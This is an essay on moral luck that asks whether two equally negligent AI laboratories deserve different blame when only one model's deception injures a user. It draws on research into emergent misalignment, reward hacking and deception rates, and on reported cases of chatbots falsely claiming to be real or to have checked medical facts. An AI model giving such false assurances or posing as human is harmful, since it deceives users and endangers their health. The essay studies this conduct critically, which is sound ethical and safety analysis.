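# Moral luck and AI laboratories whose models deceive users: should the harm that results affect blame?

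## The two-laboratory case and the ideas behind it

Moral luck occurs when people correctly judge someone morally for something that depends on factors she did not control. The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the expression as the title of a 1976 paper. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied with a paper also called *Moral Luck*, which gave the problem the form in which most philosophers now discuss it. Williams had expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction, because on a view that draws on Immanuel Kant, what a person deserves depends on what she willed and not on luck. Yet most people blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose target happened to trip and so escaped the bullet, even though the would-be murderer did not control the trip.

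Carelessness raises the same puzzle, and companies can be careless as well as people.

### The case

Suppose that two AI laboratories, companies that train AI models and release them to the public, gather and filter their training data by the same methods, run the same tests, print the same warnings for users and decide to release on the same grounds. Both are negligent, meaning that they take less care than one could reasonably expect of them. Both models have a deceptive disposition, which is a tendency to produce false beliefs in users, whether or not the model intends to. Each model often tells users that it has looked something up when it has not. One person asks the first laboratory's model whether two medicines are safe together. The model replies that it has checked and that they are safe, but it has not checked, and the combination is dangerous. She takes both and is permanently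 injured. The second laboratory's model gives its users false assurances just as often, but nobody is harmed.

Call the first company the unlucky laboratory and the second the lucky one. Does the injury make the unlucky laboratory more blameworthy? The question has a clear sense only if the two companies match in everything else that could bear on blame:

- what each laboratory did, from the choice of data to the release;
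- what its staff knew at the time, and what they could have found out with reasonable effort;
- what it wanted (neither set out to mislead anyone, and both gave the risk the same small weight);
- how strong the model's deceptive disposition is, how many people use the model and what they ask it;
- the expected harm, which is the average number of serious injuries that the practice would cause over many repetitions.

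The comparison excludes conduct after the injury. If the unlucky laboratory hides the incident, or the lucky one quietly repairs its model, people can judge that new conduct separately. The case also supposes that whoever judges the laboratories knows everything described above. In practice, an injury is often the first sign that a company was careless, so it would be reasonable to think worse of a company on learning of one. Here the injury adds no evidence of carelessness, because the judge already knows that both laboratories were careless.

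Under modern law, we can call two large organisations equally careless without looking into anyone's mind. The American legal scholar Gregory Keating, in *Negligent Wrongs*, describes how courts turned negligence from a state of mind into a standard of conduct. Two companies that fall short of the same standard by the same margin are equally negligent, whatever their engineers felt.

### Control, and four ways to lack it

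The control principle makes it seem obvious that the two laboratories are equally to blame. It holds that others may assess a person morally only to the extent that what they assess her for depends on factors under her control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the principle with a corollary that two people ought not to receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. Ordinary reactions strongly support the principle. If a woman steps on your toes, you are cross with her until you learn that somebody pushed her.

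The corollary implies that the two laboratories are equally blameworthy. The unlucky laboratory could have prevented the injury with proper care, and in that sense it controlled the outcome. But the lucky laboratory could have taken the same care, so this control can't justify blaming one more than the other. Once the models were released, neither company controlled whether a user would ask the dangerous question, believe the answer and act on it before anyone caught the mistake.

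Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck that can affect moral judgment. Resultant luck is luck in how one's conduct turns out, as with the gunman whose target trips. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one has to face. For example, a German who served the Nazis might have led a harmless life if business had taken him to Argentina in time. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determined one's choices, which raises the problem of free will.

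The two laboratories differ only in resultant luck, but the other kinds of luck also raise a problem for anyone who appeals to the control principle. If luck in results cannot affect blame, why should luck in circumstances? Neither laboratory chose the rivals and investors who pressed it to release quickly. Nagel thought that the principle, applied consistently, leaves almost nothing to judge, because the area of genuine agency shrinks "to an extensionless point". He did not conclude that the principle is false. He argued that people cannot drop it as a bad generalisation because it persuades them in each new case, and he doubted that the problem has a solution.

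Negligence poses a problem for the principle even before any harm occurs. *Moral Responsibility and Negligence* (2025) presents it as a direct challenge to the claim that responsibility requires control. A driver whose attention wanders, for example, usually does not decide to let it wander. The problem is smaller for a laboratory that chose its tests in meetings and approved a release in writing, and the two-laboratory case assumes that both companies were negligent.

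### Unchecked brakes and a shoe sale

Nagel's best-known example of luck in results is a truck driver who runs over a child. Suppose the driver did nothing wrong. He will still feel terrible in a way that a bystander would not. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret of someone whose own action caused a harm, even without fault. Nagel does not count this case as moral luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. Now suppose he had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death. He will blame himself for the child's death, but if no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes. "Yet the negligence is the same in both cases," Nagel writes, and the driver had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

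The pattern holds for worse conduct too. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement commits a far less serious offence than one who swerves into pedestrians, and other people reproach him much less.

Nagel argues that such reactions are more than shock that would fade on calm reflection, because people can state the verdict in advance. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. An observer who knew everything about the two laboratories could have said something similar on the day of release, before anyone was hurt. This shows that the judgment is stable but not that it is correct, and Nagel himself admits that it looks absurd if people can be blamed only for what they control.

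The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1995) raises the same problem about money in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, with a story that Keating (2006) quotes at length in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*. Two drivers named Fate and Fortune pass through a shopping district at about the speed limit, and each turns his head to look at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road after a few seconds and drives on. Fate fails to see that the traffic has slowed, and he hits a motorcycle. Its rider, Mr Hurt, breaks his back and will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for 5 million dollars, which Waldron calls quite modest for such an injury. The claim is enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

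Lapses like these are very common. Keating cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., one with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. He says elsewhere that people hardly blame a driver like Fortune at all.

That reaction may not carry over to the lucky laboratory. Fortune's lapse lasted a few seconds, and nearly every driver has had one like it. A laboratory's carelessness lasts for months, involves many people who have time to think, and puts many strangers at risk. Someone can consistently think that Fortune deserves almost no blame and that the lucky laboratory deserves a great deal. Comparing the drivers helps with the narrower question of whether the crash adds to whatever blame was already there.

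### Blame, liability and answerability

Keating distinguishes how much blame someone deserves from whether he has to make good the harm, though Waldron's story and Nagel's seem to raise a single problem. In Waldron's story, having to make good the harm ruins Fate. The laboratory case involves three concepts that need to be kept separate.

Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves, which may differ from how much it receives. A company can deserve severe blame but escape notice, or suffer a public scandal out of proportion to its fault. Blame also has a scope, which is what one is to blame for, and a degree, which is how much one is to blame. The unlucky laboratory is plainly to blame for an injury, and the lucky one is not. The dispute is over whether the unlucky laboratory is therefore to blame to a higher degree.

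Liability is a duty, usually a legal one, to bear the cost of a harm, and it can exist without blame. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists four elements of a negligence claim in common-law countries: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, caused harm by the breach, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Without harm there is no claim, so the lucky laboratory can be as negligent as its twin, in the ordinary sense of the word, and owe no one compensation. Luck also affects how much a defendant owes. *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (John Goldberg and Zipursky, 2007) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an "eggshell skull", someone so fragile that a modest blow does enormous damage.

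The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, calls a person morally answerable if others can sensibly ask her for the reasons that, in her eyes, justified her conduct. He thinks causing a harm is enough to make her answerable if she had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, whether or not she was at fault. Even Williams's blameless lorry driver must face the child's parents, acknowledge his part and tell them what care he took. It would be callous of him to put the death down to bad luck and walk off. If he can show that he took due care, he escapes blame but still has a duty to answer. By this test the unlucky laboratory owes the injured woman an answer for her injury. The lucky laboratory injured no one, but people can still sensibly ask why it released the model in that condition.

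The three concepts overlap in practice. Keating warns against drawing too sharp a line between the moral and the legal, because a court that finds someone negligent also expresses disapproval, and the legal duty to repair a harm rests partly on a moral one. This is one reason people arguing about an AI company after an accident easily move from "it should pay" to "it behaved worse than its competitors".

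### A company as the thing to blame

Blaming a laboratory makes sense only if a company can deserve blame. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers who write on the subject regard institutions as moral agents. Companies make decisions through board votes, strategies and policies, and they are legal persons. In Porter and colleagues' view, an AI model is neither a moral agent nor a legal person, since it cannot choose to act differently, so blame cannot rest with the model. They think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

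Readers who dislike the idea of a guilty company can therefore blame its staff instead, but the puzzle remains. Every engineer, tester and executive at the unlucky laboratory has a counterpart at the lucky one who did the same work with the same care, and the corollary of the control principle applies to each pair. One complication is the problem of many hands: so many people shape an AI system that it is hard to trace a harm fairly to any one of them. Kiener replies that responsibility is not a fixed quantity divided among contributors, so many people can each be answerable for the same injury. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, likewise treats it as unjustifiable that developers are central to the industry but marginal as moral agents.

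The other complication is that harm tends to concentrate blame on the person most directly involved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but investigators also documented engineering failures. Only the driver was held criminally liable, and prosecutors never charged Uber's self-driving unit. If blame goes to individuals, an injury may change who is blamed as well as how much.

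### Three answers

According to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, luck in results affects the scope of responsibility but not its degree. The unlucky laboratory is to blame for an injury as well as a careless release, but both laboratories are equally to blame. This view keeps the control principle intact for results.

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, thinks the harm adds to the blame. People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and they feel guiltier when their own carelessness hurts someone. Moore argues that the best explanation of these reactions is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. His opponents explain the reactions in other ways, and the dispute depends largely on whose explanation is better. Anyone who agrees with Moore must also explain how harm and fault combine. Nagel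 observes that overall culpability seems to match the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would leave the lucky laboratory with no blame, since the seriousness of its outcome is zero. But Nagel's own driver blames himself a little for neglecting his brakes even when the road stays empty, so the formula needs at least a separate term for carelessness.

The remaining answer combines equal blame with unequal duties. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, including those for which one is not to blame. She compares it to generosity because it involves giving more than justice requires. Stricter versions of this answer hold that the injurer owes repair and an explanation. On either version, the unlucky laboratory ought to compensate the injured woman and explain itself to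 her. The lucky laboratory is equally to blame but has no injured user to compensate or explain itself to.

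## Where chance enters between training a model and harming a user

The woman in the two-laboratory case came to harm because five things happened in a row:

1. Training gave the model a deceptive disposition.
2. The model gave a deceptive answer to her in particular.
3. She believed the answer and relied on it.
4. Relying on it injured her.
5. Somebody noticed the injury and traced it to the model.

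A laboratory controls part of each step between training and harm and leaves the rest to chance. The more it leaves to chance, the more easily two equally careless laboratories can get different results.

### What comes out of training

A laboratory chooses its training data and method, how long to train and how thoroughly to test. It cannot directly choose how the finished model behaves, which depends partly on random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. In fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, the seed typically determines the order of the examples and the starting values of some of the numbers that training adjusts. Two developers who differ only in their seeds have taken the same care, even if their models behave differently.

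In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed. They scored the results on SORRY-Bench, a test of how readily models go along with unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small model from Meta's Llama family scored 0.73 for harmfulness in one run and 0.82 in another, though some of that gap may come from randomness in how the models write their answers. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than the original, so here the seed affected only how much worse the model became.

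Random seeds made a bigger difference in Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared each result with a twin trained on secure code. Their test prompts covered deception, manipulation and other misconduct. Two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. One of those three, a large Llama model, scored 2.06 points worse than its twin on a ten-point scale with one seed. With the other seed it scored 0.99 points worse, which was not statistically significant. A weaker effect may have been present with both seeds, and two seeds are too few to show how often a training recipe produces a misaligned model.

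Two other experiments used three seeds each. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model to answer in a preferred style also made its answers more stereotyped. The increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points, and only the largest was statistically established. *Why2Speak* (2026) is more relevant to honesty because it measures how far a model's actions depend on the reasoning it states. Under one training objective, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the three seeds. The runs varied by more than the difference between the two objectives the researchers were comparing.

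None of these experiments measured how often a model misleads ordinary users, and the results of a laboratory's full training process may vary more or less than theirs did. But they do show that the same care can produce models that behave differently.

A laboratory that can't pick a good seed in advance can still train more than once and test each result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes on the untested assumption that the same recipe would give the same score twice. When only the seed was changed, scores varied between runs by roughly twice the error margin that people usually quote.

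Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of their models during training. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. The safe stopping point varied with the seed, and for one model it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A laboratory that always stops at the same step therefore relies partly on luck, and testing each run during training would make it rely on luck much less.

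Laboratories can also foresee some of what training will produce. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict, before training, when a model will start reward hacking, or earning high marks by exploiting flaws in the marking. The predictions held up when the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

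*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Misaligned models appeared to recover almost at once when given a few good examples, but the researchers later traced most of this to differences in response length. A laboratory controls the length of its training examples but may have no reason to suspect that length matters.

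Finished models from different companies differ by much more than the seed experiments suggest. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 software tasks in Chinese and English. On one of the two types of task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave deceptive responses 2.5% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash 90.8% of the time. A gap that wide probably reflects different decisions by the companies, but the test can't prove this because it covers only one finished version of each model and can't show what a second training run by the same company would have produced.

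Luck in what emerges from training is resultant luck for the laboratory, because the model's disposition is a result of what the laboratory did, just as the path of a bullet is a result of pulling the trigger. A deceptive disposition looks like a trait of character, which would suggest constitutive luck, but the disposition belongs to the model, and the blame in question is the laboratory's. If a third company followed the same careless recipe as the other two and, thanks to a different seed, got an honest model, by the control principle it would be as blameworthy as they are, even though its model never deceived anyone.

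### Who gets the deceptive answer

After training, the laboratory decides whether to release the model, to how many people and with what safeguards, but not who will ask it a dangerous question on a given day.

Companies have released models with known kinds of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* safety document names two in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

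How often users encounter such behaviour is harder to establish. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the new model for deception on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Some kinds of misbehaviour were more common than in the previous model and others were less common. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms. It also warned that its estimates probably have a meaningful bias.

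A more definite figure exists for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though in a different setting. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the most common kind of misbehaviour occurred in 0.251% of coding tasks drawn from the work of OpenAI's own employees, or about one in 400. The rate is not for public use, and it includes misbehaviour other than deception. For the next flagship model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. These figures don't show how often a person asking about her medicines will get a false assurance.

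Laboratories can still learn a good deal before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations with a new model to see how it would have answered. When the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

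The company controls how many people are exposed. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million received a dangerous false answer each week, that would be 700 people. A company with a thousand users and the same flaw would probably go for years without a case. OpenAI also told Duffy that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so the risk depends partly on how long a person keeps talking.

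### Whether the user believes it

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former cook from New Jersey, set out to meet a woman he had been messaging on Facebook. She was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was real. It replied "I'm REAL" and gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they could not stop him.

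Meta did not control Wongbandue's state of mind, but it strongly influenced what a person in that state would believe. The conversation opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath the persona's name, while a blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. Horwitz also saw an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people, so the company's written rules allowed this deception, whatever part training played in it.

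A model's manner, which laboratories shape deliberately, also affects whether people trust it. Business Standard describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 that covered 11 models and 2,405 participants. The models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than humans did, and agreeable answers could make people more convinced that they were right. In a *Nature* study published in April 2026, five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and were more likely to endorse false beliefs.

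### From reliance to injury

Wongbandue was hurrying through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train when he fell near a university car park, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. Four months later, the same persona, Billie, was still telling users it was real, and it invited a Reuters reporter on a date at an actual rooftop bar. The reporter knew Billie was a chatbot and came to no harm. The two invitations were much the same, but Wongbandue was confused and fell, and Meta controlled neither his confusion nor his fall that night.

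The family appears not to have sued, and no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Horwitz describes no legal claim, only the family's wish to warn the public, and Meta declined to comment on the death. Two registers of AI incidents treat causation differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* presents the link as something Reuters reported. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classifies the chatbot as having directly contributed to the death, though the OECD does not treat such entries as its official view.

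Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. On 27 October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision but then devised a plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days. It also allegedly advised her to hide the change from her doctors and attributed her worrying symptoms to her brain adjusting. On 11 February she asked about a pain in her head, and the chatbot allegedly replied that it was "not dangerous". The medical examiner estimated that she died the next day.

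These are allegations, and no court has tested them. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that a test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level at which it normally works. Neither finding establishes that ChatGPT caused the death or that OpenAI is legally responsible. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Wan had used an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is estimated to have died.

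If the allegations are true, Wan's case involves less chance than the medicines case in the thought experiment, where a woman asks one question and gets one false answer. Wan voiced concern about reducing her medicine at least 158 times, according to a *New York Times* review of her messages that Mint cites. Each time, the model could have sent her to a doctor, and a persistent flaw is unlikely to stay hidden through that many exchanges. Her body's response was still a matter of chance. Business Standard mentions a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT gave him false advice about recurring dizziness and discouraged him from seeking care. He says that he then suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs, but he survived and filed his own lawsuit.

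### Whether anyone traces the injury

Wongbandue's family looked through his phone the day after his fall. They found nothing in his calls and texts, and only then opened his Facebook messages. The public learned of the case in August, almost five months after he died. Another family found its evidence by accident. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025) reports that his parents had expected to find Snapchat discussions or strange internet searches on his phone, but found more than 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT.

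A laboratory can make such discoveries more likely by keeping records, monitoring conversations, investigating complaints and publishing what it finds. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools such as a web browser. Such monitoring can catch a bad answer, but it can't show what happened to the user after the chat.

Luck in whether anyone traces an injury to a model differs from luck in the other steps because it doesn't change what happened to anyone. The model caused the injury whether or not anyone makes the connection. This luck doesn't affect how much blame a company deserves, but it does affect how much the company receives, partly because people take a known injury as a sign of carelessness.

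### How often only one of two laboratories causes harm

Let m be the number of serious injuries a laboratory's model is expected to cause in a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use the model that year. One in a thousand gets a false assurance about something dangerous, one in a hundred of those people acts on it, and one in a hundred of those who act is seriously injured. Multiplying these gives m = 0.1, or one injury every ten years on average.

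Each user in this example has a one in ten million chance of injury. If injuries to different users are independent, the chance that nobody is injured is very close to e^(−m), where m is the expected number of injuries. The chance that the laboratory injures at least one person is therefore 1 − e^(−m). For two such laboratories, the chance that exactly one injures somebody is 2e^(−m)(1 − e^(−m)), with the factor of two because it could be either laboratory.

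| Users per laboratory | Expected injuries (m) | Neither injures anyone | Exactly one does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 7 million | 0.7 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 million | 3 | 0.2% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 million | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The chance that only one of the two laboratories injures someone peaks at 50%, when each is as likely as not to do so. With a hundred million users each, this almost never happens, so the pure two-laboratory case fits rare harms and small deployments. The flaw is the same in every row of the table, and only the number of users changes. A laboratory chooses that number, whether by limiting a trial to a few thousand people or by opening the model to everyone. A company that releases a flawed model to a hundred million people can hardly call the resulting injuries bad luck, though luck may determine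 who suffers them.

The table assumes that the two models are equally deceptive. Chance in training doesn't average out across users in the same way, because all of a laboratory's users get a model from the same training run. Suppose a careless recipe produces a dangerous model half the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the average is still ten injuries. The dangerous model must then cause about 20. If two laboratories follow this recipe, there is a 50% chance that only one of them injures anybody, even with a hundred million users each.

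Most measured differences between seeds are less stark than this. If injuries rose in line with the harmfulness score, a model scoring 0.82 would injure somewhat more people than one scoring 0.73, and both would injure many. The three models that Schreiber and Goldstein found to be misaligned with only one seed are closer to the stark case.

Imperfect tracing can also make one laboratory look harmless when both have injured people. Suppose that two laboratories' models are each expected to injure seven people, and that people trace only one injury in ten to the model. Each laboratory will almost certainly injure someone. But each averages only 0.7 traced injuries, so there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two has a known victim. Observers would think the other laboratory was lucky, although its model would typically have injured about seven people.

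## The view that equally careless laboratories deserve equal blame

Chance can give two equally careless laboratories different results, because it can affect how a model trains, whether a user asks a dangerous question, and whether she acts on the answer. An old view holds that none of this changes how much blame either laboratory deserves. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant says that a good will would keep its full worth even if bad fortune stopped it from achieving anything: "like a jewel, it would still shine by itself". Nagel assumed that Kant would also have said that a bad will is no better for having failed. Adam Smith wrote that all praise and blame must in the end belong "to the intention or affection of the heart", though he also noticed that people let results sway them.

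Neither company meant to mislead anyone, so both might escape blame if only intentions counted. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that people have a duty to find out what their actions are likely to do, as well as to mean well. Someone who drives through a city at eighty miles an hour after dark, ignoring what he knows about speed, is culpable even if he has no wish to hit anyone. Acting without a minimum of inquiry is irresponsible, and that minimum rises with the stakes. A person may reasonably stop inquiring when further inquiry would do less good than acting.

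By this standard, both laboratories stopped investigating at the same point, and too soon. Rosebury also thinks that a fair judge must consider what someone knew, and could have found out, at the time of the decision. The two laboratories made that decision when they released their models, so everything that affects how much blame they deserve is settled before any user types a question.

### To blame for more, but not more to blame

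Still, it would be strange to say that the unlucky laboratory is not to blame for the woman's injury. The view can avoid saying so by using Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of blame. He imagines two gunmen, George and Georg, who are alike in every respect, including their mental states. George shoots Henry dead. Georg fires at Henrik, but a bird flies into the bullet's path and stops it.

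Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, shows how two sensible thoughts about this pair seem to conflict. One is that George is to blame for a death and Georg is not, which suggests that George is more blameworthy. The other is that the two men are equally blameworthy, which suggests that George isn't to blame for the death after all. Both inferences assume that being to blame for more things means being more to blame. Without that assumption, George can be to blame for a death and still deserve exactly as much blame as Georg.

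Swenson finds the same pattern where someone fails to act. John sees a child drowning and thinks he could easily save her, but can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached her. Jane also can't be bothered to save a drowning child, but there are no sharks at her beach. Jane is to blame for a child's death and John is not, but it is hard to believe that John is a better person than Jane because of the sharks.

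Swenson proposes a way for someone to be to blame for an extra thing without deserving extra blame. Suppose that George and Georg each deserve ten units of blame, but only George kills someone. If all ten units attached to the attempt, any blame for the killing would be more than George deserves. Swenson answers that the ten units are for the whole course of action, and people can divide them up in more than one way. They can assign Georg's units only to things such as the decision and the shot, but they can assign some or all of George's to the death.

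On this view, an observer who condemns the unlucky laboratory's release on the first day, before learning of the injury, is not wrong to do so. Once she learns of it, she can direct her blame at the injury, and it might be disrespectful to the injured woman to keep talking only about inadequate testing. But she shouldn't blame the laboratory more than she already did.

Zimmerman holds that for moral assessment "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing" (quoted in Andrew Khoury's chapter on moral luck in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*). Swenson thinks scope does matter, both to who should pay for a loss and to how people relate to one another. For example, a man whose friend saves him from drowning has a closer bond with that friend than if the friend had thrown a raft to someone in no danger. By the same reasoning, the injured woman has a grievance against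 the unlucky laboratory that nobody has against the lucky one.

Zimmerman argues that the two parties are equally to blame because the luckier one would freely have done the same harm but for something outside its control. The lucky laboratory would have injured the woman if she had happened to use its model. He also applies this idea to luck in circumstances and temperament, so critics say that anyone who discounts luck in results must discount all luck. Swenson's argument about the gunmen requires only the narrower claim about results.

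### The last shot of a tied game

Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, argues that we already assess some choices outside morality without regard to their results. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a basketball coach has to decide who takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge whether she chose rationally by how likely each player was to score, given what she knew. Whether the shot goes in doesn't change that judgment, so picking her worst shooter on a whim is foolish even if he scores.

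The example shows only that such an assessment is possible. Enoch argues that people should want one in morality because it helps with prediction. How well someone played her hand is a better guide to what she will do next than whether she won. Suppose each of the two laboratories causes one serious injury a year on average and neither changes anything. By the formula in the previous section, each has a 63% chance of injuring somebody next year, whichever one had a victim this year, so a man choosing a chatbot for his elderly mother would have no reason to prefer the lucky laboratory's.

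The appeal to prediction is questionable because people often do predict from past results, rationally or not. According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers start from the purpose of blame and reach a different conclusion about outcomes. It also describes the comparison with the coach as plausible even without prediction, since anyone who lets results affect moral assessment but not rational assessment has to explain the difference. Bernard Williams would have rejected the premise that a decision should be judged by its odds rather than its result. He gave the example of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art, and thought that success could justify the decision afterwards. The analogy will persuade only people who already judge the coach by the odds, though that is probably most people.

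### A formula that looks only at beliefs

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) state a similar idea mathematically. Their degree of blameworthiness depends on what the agent believed before acting and how burdensome the alternatives would have been.

Let a be what the agent did, a′ something it could have done instead, and φ the bad outcome. Let δ be the amount by which, in the agent's view, a made φ more likely than a′ would have. If a did not make φ more likely, δ is zero. Let c be the expected cost of an action, and let N be a number, larger than any of these costs, that sets how far expense counts as an excuse. A large N means that it counts for little. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, compared with a′, is then:

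δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The overall degree is the highest figure that any alternative produces.

For the laboratories, let φ be the event that the model seriously injures at least one user in a year. Suppose the careless release has an expected harm of 1, which makes φ 63% likely, and proper testing would have cut the expected harm to 0.1, which makes φ 9.5% likely. The difference, δ, is about 0.54. If proper testing costs 1 unit more and N is 10, the formula gives 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.48. Cancelling the release would have eliminated the risk, so δ would be 0.63, but if cancelling costs 5 units, the formula gives only about 0.32. The degree of blameworthiness is the higher figure, 0.48.

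That is the figure for both laboratories. The calculation doesn't include whether anyone was injured, so a judge could have finished it on the day of release. The figure depends heavily on the choice of N, which is a moral judgement about how far expense excuses a laboratory, but the two laboratories' figures are equal whatever N is.

The formula is awkward for negligence, because a careless laboratory may not know how careless it is. Suppose that a laboratory hardly tested its model and sincerely believed that the expected harm was 0.2, and so that an injury was only 18% likely. Comparing its conduct with proper testing gives about 0.08, and comparing it with cancelling the release gives about 0.09, so its blameworthiness is 0.09, less than a fifth of the earlier figure. A laboratory could then reduce its blame by not investigating the risk. Rosebury's duty to inquire suggests the remedy,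 which is to use the beliefs that the laboratory would have held after a reasonable investigation. Since the two laboratories knew the same things and could have found out the same things, they are equally blameworthy on either method.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility, alongside blameworthiness and intention. This is close to Zimmerman's division, with causation helping to determine what an agent is responsible for. But their formula for blameworthiness is a definition, and anyone who thinks harm adds to blame will say it leaves something out.

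### Two drunk drivers

A defender of equal blame also has to explain why unequal blame seems so natural. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor try to do this with two drivers, Arnold and Brian, who both run a red light while knowing they are too drunk to drive. Arnold gets home safely, but Brian kills a pedestrian.

The legal philosophers Enoch and Marmor accept that Brian has killed someone and Arnold has not, and that most legal systems will punish Brian much more harshly. They also accept that Brian should feel agent-regret, which Arnold need not, and that he would be a morally worse person if he didn't. They deny only that Brian is more to blame than Arnold.

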